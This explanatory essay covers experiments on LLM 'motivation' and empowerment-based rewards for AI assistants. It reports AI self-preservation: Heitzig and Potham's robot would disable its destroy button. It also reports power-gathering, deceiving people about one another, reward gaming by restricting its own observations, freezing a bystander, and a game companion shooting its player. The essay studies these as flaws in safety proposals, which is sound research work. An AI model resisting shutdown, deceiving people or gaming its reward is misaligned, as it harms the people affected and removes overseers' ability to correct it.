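The closest imitation of Deci's payments is in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models rated counting to a billion low and explaining code high. Before some tasks, the researchers added a sentence promising $1,000 for success.

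The offer raised the models' stated motivation and made them more likely to choose that task over another, but it did not reliably improve their work. Telling them that a task was pointless had a more consistent effect, reducing their effort and the quality of their answers.

The agreement between the models' ratings and choices doesn't show that the models wanted money. People often write about money making work more attractive, and a model trained on their writing could reproduce the pattern. The ratings also correlated moderately (0.47) with what volunteers thought would motivate a typical person.

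This experiment can't detect crowding-out, because it measured the effect of an offer only while the offer was in place. Nahum and colleagues did not train the models, and they ran the main experiments in separate sessions, so an earlier reward couldn't affect a later choice. The closest they came to testing for crowding-out was asking models how motivated they would be to do a similar task. They never withdrew a reward and then left a model free to choose.

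### An experiment that would test crowding-out

An easy test would be to pay a model for a task over several rounds of one conversation, tell it that the money has run out, and let it choose what to do next. But the model's training data probably included descriptions of Deci's experiments, so it could simply imitate his students.

A better test would change the model's weights. Researchers could find something harmless that a model chooses about half the time when nobody tells it what to do, such as writing short poems, so that there is room for a rise or a fall. They would then train four sets of copies:

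| Copies | Reward in training | What the model reads about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promised | For poems | A promise, before it chooses, that poems earn a high score |
| Surprise | For poems | News of the score, but only after it has written the poem |
| Silent | For poems | Nothing |
| Control | For unrelated tasks | Nothing |

After training, the researchers would remove every mention of scores and count how often each copy chose poems. Each set would need several training runs, because identical training can give quite different results, as Jose and Stastny's range of scores shows.

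If only ordinary reinforcement matters, all three rewarded sets of copies should choose poems more often than before. If the promise works like an inoculation prompt, the promised copies should gain less than the surprise and silent ones. Crowding-out would require the promised copies to choose poems less often than they did at the start and less often than the control copies, without the same result in the other rewarded copies.

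If that happened, the researchers should put the promise back. A model that returned to writing poems only when it saw the promise might have learned to treat the promise as a cue, without losing any interest in poems. To check, the researchers could let the same copies choose between reading poems and reading something else, since the promise never mentioned reading. If interest in poems had faded, the copies that were given the promise should also choose to read poems less often.

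## Assistants rewarded for people's control

Developers who reward a model for honesty or fairness must decide what those words mean in every case they score. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed a reward that avoids such judgements. The robot acts to increase a person's empowerment, which is how much the person's possible actions can affect what they later observe. The pendulum that helped its weaker neighbour upright followed the same principle.

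Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Salge and Polani thought words like "harm" were too ambiguous for a machine, so they replaced each law with a quantity measured in bits. They represented protection as the person's control over what the person senses, obedience as the person's control over what the robot senses, and self-preservation as the robot's own empowerment.

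In one simulation, a laser barrier stopped a person but couldn't hurt the robot. The person had the most control when the robot stood in the beam, making a gap to cross through. The robot gained nothing by doing this until the person was close enough to cross. It also had a reason to keep its distance, because standing too close would get in the person's way.

### Helping without guessing the goal

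Most earlier assistants tried to work out what a person wanted and then help with that. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, left out the guessing:

r = r_task + c × E_person

Here r_task covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_person is the person's empowerment, and c sets how much it counts.

In the first experiment, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side. Only the assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that had to guess which of two possible goals was the real one always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When it had to treat every cell as a possible goal, it succeeded only half the time. It sometimes put a block on the real goal, and the person then waited next to the block, giving no further clues. The assistant that increased the person's empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed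 4.8 steps.

Twenty volunteers tried to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could override their commands. Computing empowerment would have taken too long, so the researchers simulated ten random flights from each position and used the spread of their end points as a bonus in the copilot's reward. Volunteers landed 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. Both copilots also earned a reward for landing, so the study tested control as an addition to a task reward. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, probably because a craft can reach more places from the air than from the ground.

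### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Random simulations work poorly in complicated worlds. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead had the assistant learn from experience which future states tend to follow a person's actions. Its reward compares two probabilities:

r = log₂(P(future | state, person's action) / P(future | state))

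Suppose a cook steps left. The assistant now gives an 80% chance that the cook will soon be at the stove, up from the 40% it would have given without knowing about the step. Its reward is log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. If a crate blocks the way and the chance is 10% with or without that knowledge, the reward is 0, so the assistant has a reason to move the crate.

Probabilities over whole images are hard to calculate, so the method uses learned representations, which are lists of numbers:

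1. One network turns the current state and both agents' actions into a list.
2. A second network does the same without the person's action.
3. A third turns a later state into a list.
4. Training makes the first two lists match the third when the later state really followed, and differ from it when the later state came from some other moment.
5. The assistant's reward is how well the first list matches the third, minus how well the second does. This difference estimates the logarithm above, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

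This measure counts what a person tends to do, whereas the original definition counts everything they could do. This keeps the assistant from pursuing control that nobody uses. But someone who presses the same button every morning has no measured influence at that moment, however many other buttons there are, so the assistant gets no reward for keeping the others working.

On the block-moving task, the new method matched Du's with two blocks, though it learned more slowly. It did much better with five, seven or ten blocks, where Du's method did worse than an assistant acting at random. Myers and colleagues then tried Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The table gives the average game reward in three kitchens.

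| Kitchen | Learned influence | Inferring the cook's reward | Du's method | Random assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method came first in every kitchen, but neither of its two rivals clearly beat the random assistant in any of them. The results are therefore little evidence of how the method compares with an assistant that guesses goals well. The tests also used a program trained to imitate people as the cook, rather than a person.

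Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and reward for sufficiently far-sighted assistants:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is the person's empowerment, J is their average reward across possible goals, β is how reliably they choose better actions, and e is about 2.72. Raising E therefore raises the minimum possible J. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that goals are spread evenly over all states. Real people's goals aren't spread evenly, so the theorem has the same weakness as the arguments that count random goals.

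### A coding assistant that stops early

Most of the same researchers then turned to language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues wanted a coding assistant that would write the obvious parts of a program and leave the decisions to the programmer. They cut finished programs off at random points and trained the assistant to continue only as far as the next code was predictable.

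Predictability is the product of the probabilities a language model gives to successive tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

In a blind comparison with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens, 14 of 18 programmers said they would rather use the new assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The new assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, which may be the main reason they preferred it. But in simulations with a language model as the programmer, the method led to more correct programs than assistants with fixed length limits did, which suggests that length was not the only factor.

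The connection with empowerment is loose. A predictable choice can't carry much information about the future, so the programmer loses little control by leaving it to the assistant. But a choice can be hard to predict and still not matter. The name of a variable, for example, usually makes no difference to what the program does.

### One door, two people

These methods usually assume that the assistant affects only one person. Suppose Ana is shut in a storeroom with a small office attached, and an assistant can open the door. The rest of the building has 14 rooms she could use. Across the corridor, Ben's pass lets him into his own office and the kitchen. Ana's door opens outwards and blocks Ben's, so opening it traps him in his office. If both can reliably reach any room open to them, their control is:

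| | Door shut | Door open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2 rooms, 1 bit | 16 rooms, 4 bits |
| Ben | 2 rooms, 1 bit | 1 room, 0 bits |
| Total | 2 bits | 4 bits |

An assistant rewarded for Ana's control opens the door, and so does one rewarded for the total.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, looked for this effect in small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and movable boxes. They trained assistants to help only the user, then compared how much control the bystander had with these assistants and with one that acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander had less control with the trained assistant, in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

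| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for user's control | Rewarded for user's inferred goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96% figure is alarming. The assistant that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant calculated the user's control assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze anyone.

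The middling figures are harder to interpret. The definition counts any loss of control, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on bystanders could meet it in about half the layouts. The definition also counts failing to help. In one layout, the bystander started behind a box and the assistant left the box there, whereas a random assistant would sometimes have moved it.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's control. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this increased the bystander's control in 52% and made no clear difference in the rest. It also led the user to reach fewer goals. Rewarding the sum also doesn't protect Ben, because Ana gains more bits than he loses.

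### Counting everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective that would protect him. They first measure each person's power, W, over many possible goals, without guessing which one the person has:

W = log₂(sum of V(g)^ζ)

V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they tried, allowing for their mistakes and for what other people do. Setting ζ (zeta) above 1 makes the measure risk-averse. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, while someone with four options that each work half the time has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

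They then combine people's power into a score for each moment:

U = −(2^(−W₁) + 2^(−W₂) + …)^η

Each extra bit adds less than the one before, so the score favours people with little power. The exponent η (eta) is 1.1, slightly above 1, to discourage large sacrifices of power at one time for gains at another. With Ana's door shut, U is −(1/2 + 1/2)^1.1 = −1. With it open, U is −(1/16 + 1)^1.1 = −1.07, which is worse. Even a million rooms for Ana couldn't make up for Ben losing his last choice. But if Ana had started with no choice, the assistant would open the door at Ben's expense.

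The robot also counts future power, so a better plan is to open the door, let Ana out and shut it again. She then has 14 rooms, Ben has two, and U rises to about −0.54. The score can never rise above zero, so extra power for someone who already has plenty adds very little to it, though always something. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) goes further, with rules under which the weight given to a person falls to zero as their power grows without limit. An assistant that followed such rules might redistribute power without being asked.

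"Soft" maximisation means choosing better actions more often without always choosing the best one. Heitzig and Potham hope this will limit the damage if their measure leaves out something important.

They worked out what the objective implies in several simple situations. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who makes mistakes. If the person picks the option they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of options and β is 2, their power is 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty, so the robot would offer about six. In another, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the robot asks for confirmation twice before obeying.

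They also trained a robot in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and most of the cells. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment included only one person, so it didn't test how a robot with this objective would treat someone like Ben.

### Power gathered on someone else's behalf

A robot rewarded for giving people control has an incentive to gain some itself, as agents with most other goals do. Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot looking far enough ahead would preserve itself so that it could keep helping people. They describe a game in which enemies attacked both a player and a companion. The companion saved itself first, letting the player take minor damage, and then killed the attackers. Salge and Polani think the player might well prefer this, since a companion that survives can help again.

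The same reasoning is more worrying when the threat to the robot is its owner. Heitzig and Potham find that their robot would usually leave a pause button working but disable a destroy button, unless it thought the person was very unlikely to press it. Suppose a robot simply adds up a person's bits over time, with a discount factor of 0.99. The person has eight options (3 bits) with the robot's help and two (1 bit) without it. A working destroy button gives the person a ninth option, which adds 0.17 bits. Pressing it takes away 2 bits at every later step, or 198 in total after discounting. The robot would therefore leave the button working only if the chance of a press were below about 1 in 1,200 per step.

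This is a serious flaw in a safety proposal, because people need the button most when the robot is wrong about how helpful it is. A robot that overestimates its helpfulness will also overestimate the harm of being destroyed. Heitzig and Potham reply that such effects occur only when they increase total human power, so they may not be undesirable. But the robot acts on its own estimate of that power, which may be wrong. Their more useful suggestion is to make the robot plan as if it might at any time start acting randomly or even against people's power. It would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it.

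They also note that a robot doing research could end up with more power than the people it serves, because it might make discoveries that only it understands. Ellis and colleagues say that training an assistant to empower itself would create a power-seeking agent, but that their method doesn't pose this risk. Their claim about their method seems right for a program that completes lines of code, but an assistant that managed a company for years would have much more opportunity to gather power on its owner's behalf.

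### People who want fewer options

Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. Having a child will limit their choice of holidays, but the couple would not want an assistant to discourage them from becoming parents. Similarly, someone giving up gambling may ask an assistant to block every betting site, and an assistant that valued only keeping people's options open would be reluctant to do so.

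Du and colleagues propose combining empowerment with an estimate of the person's goal, and they accept that guessing the goal works better when the possible goals are few and known. The proposal is sensible, but it brings back the guessing their method was meant to avoid. Heitzig and Potham's limit on the number of options helps people who would be overwhelmed by choice, but it doesn't help those who have made a choice and want to be held to it. Their robot would eventually obey a command to do something irreversible, but it has a reason to delay, because the person keeps the power to decide until it acts.

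### When the measure is wrong

In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Christoph Salge describes two faults in an early game companion. It was afraid of the player, because it modeled the player as acting at random, which meant the player might shoot it at any moment. It also occasionally shot the player. A player with ten health points could lose eight or nine without losing any ability to act in the next few steps, so shooting did not affect the measure.

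The researchers fixed the first fault by having the companion assume that the player wouldn't disable it. They fixed the second by making injuries limit what the player could do, and they gave the player's empowerment slightly more weight than the companion's. Salge says that having the companion look further ahead could also have fixed the second. These are good repairs, but the researchers made them after seeing the companion misbehave, and such misbehavior would be much more dangerous in a hospital than in a game.

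Du's measure, the spread of end points, can count random scatter as control, so it could give a windy place a high score. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might raise its reward that way instead of by helping.

Heitzig and Potham's robot might mislead people about one another. If two neighbours would cooperate only if each wrongly believed that the other always cooperates, the robot could increase their measured power by encouraging that belief. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people expect of others and what those others are likely to do. This penalty would discourage that lie, but it would not discourage the robot from lying about itself.
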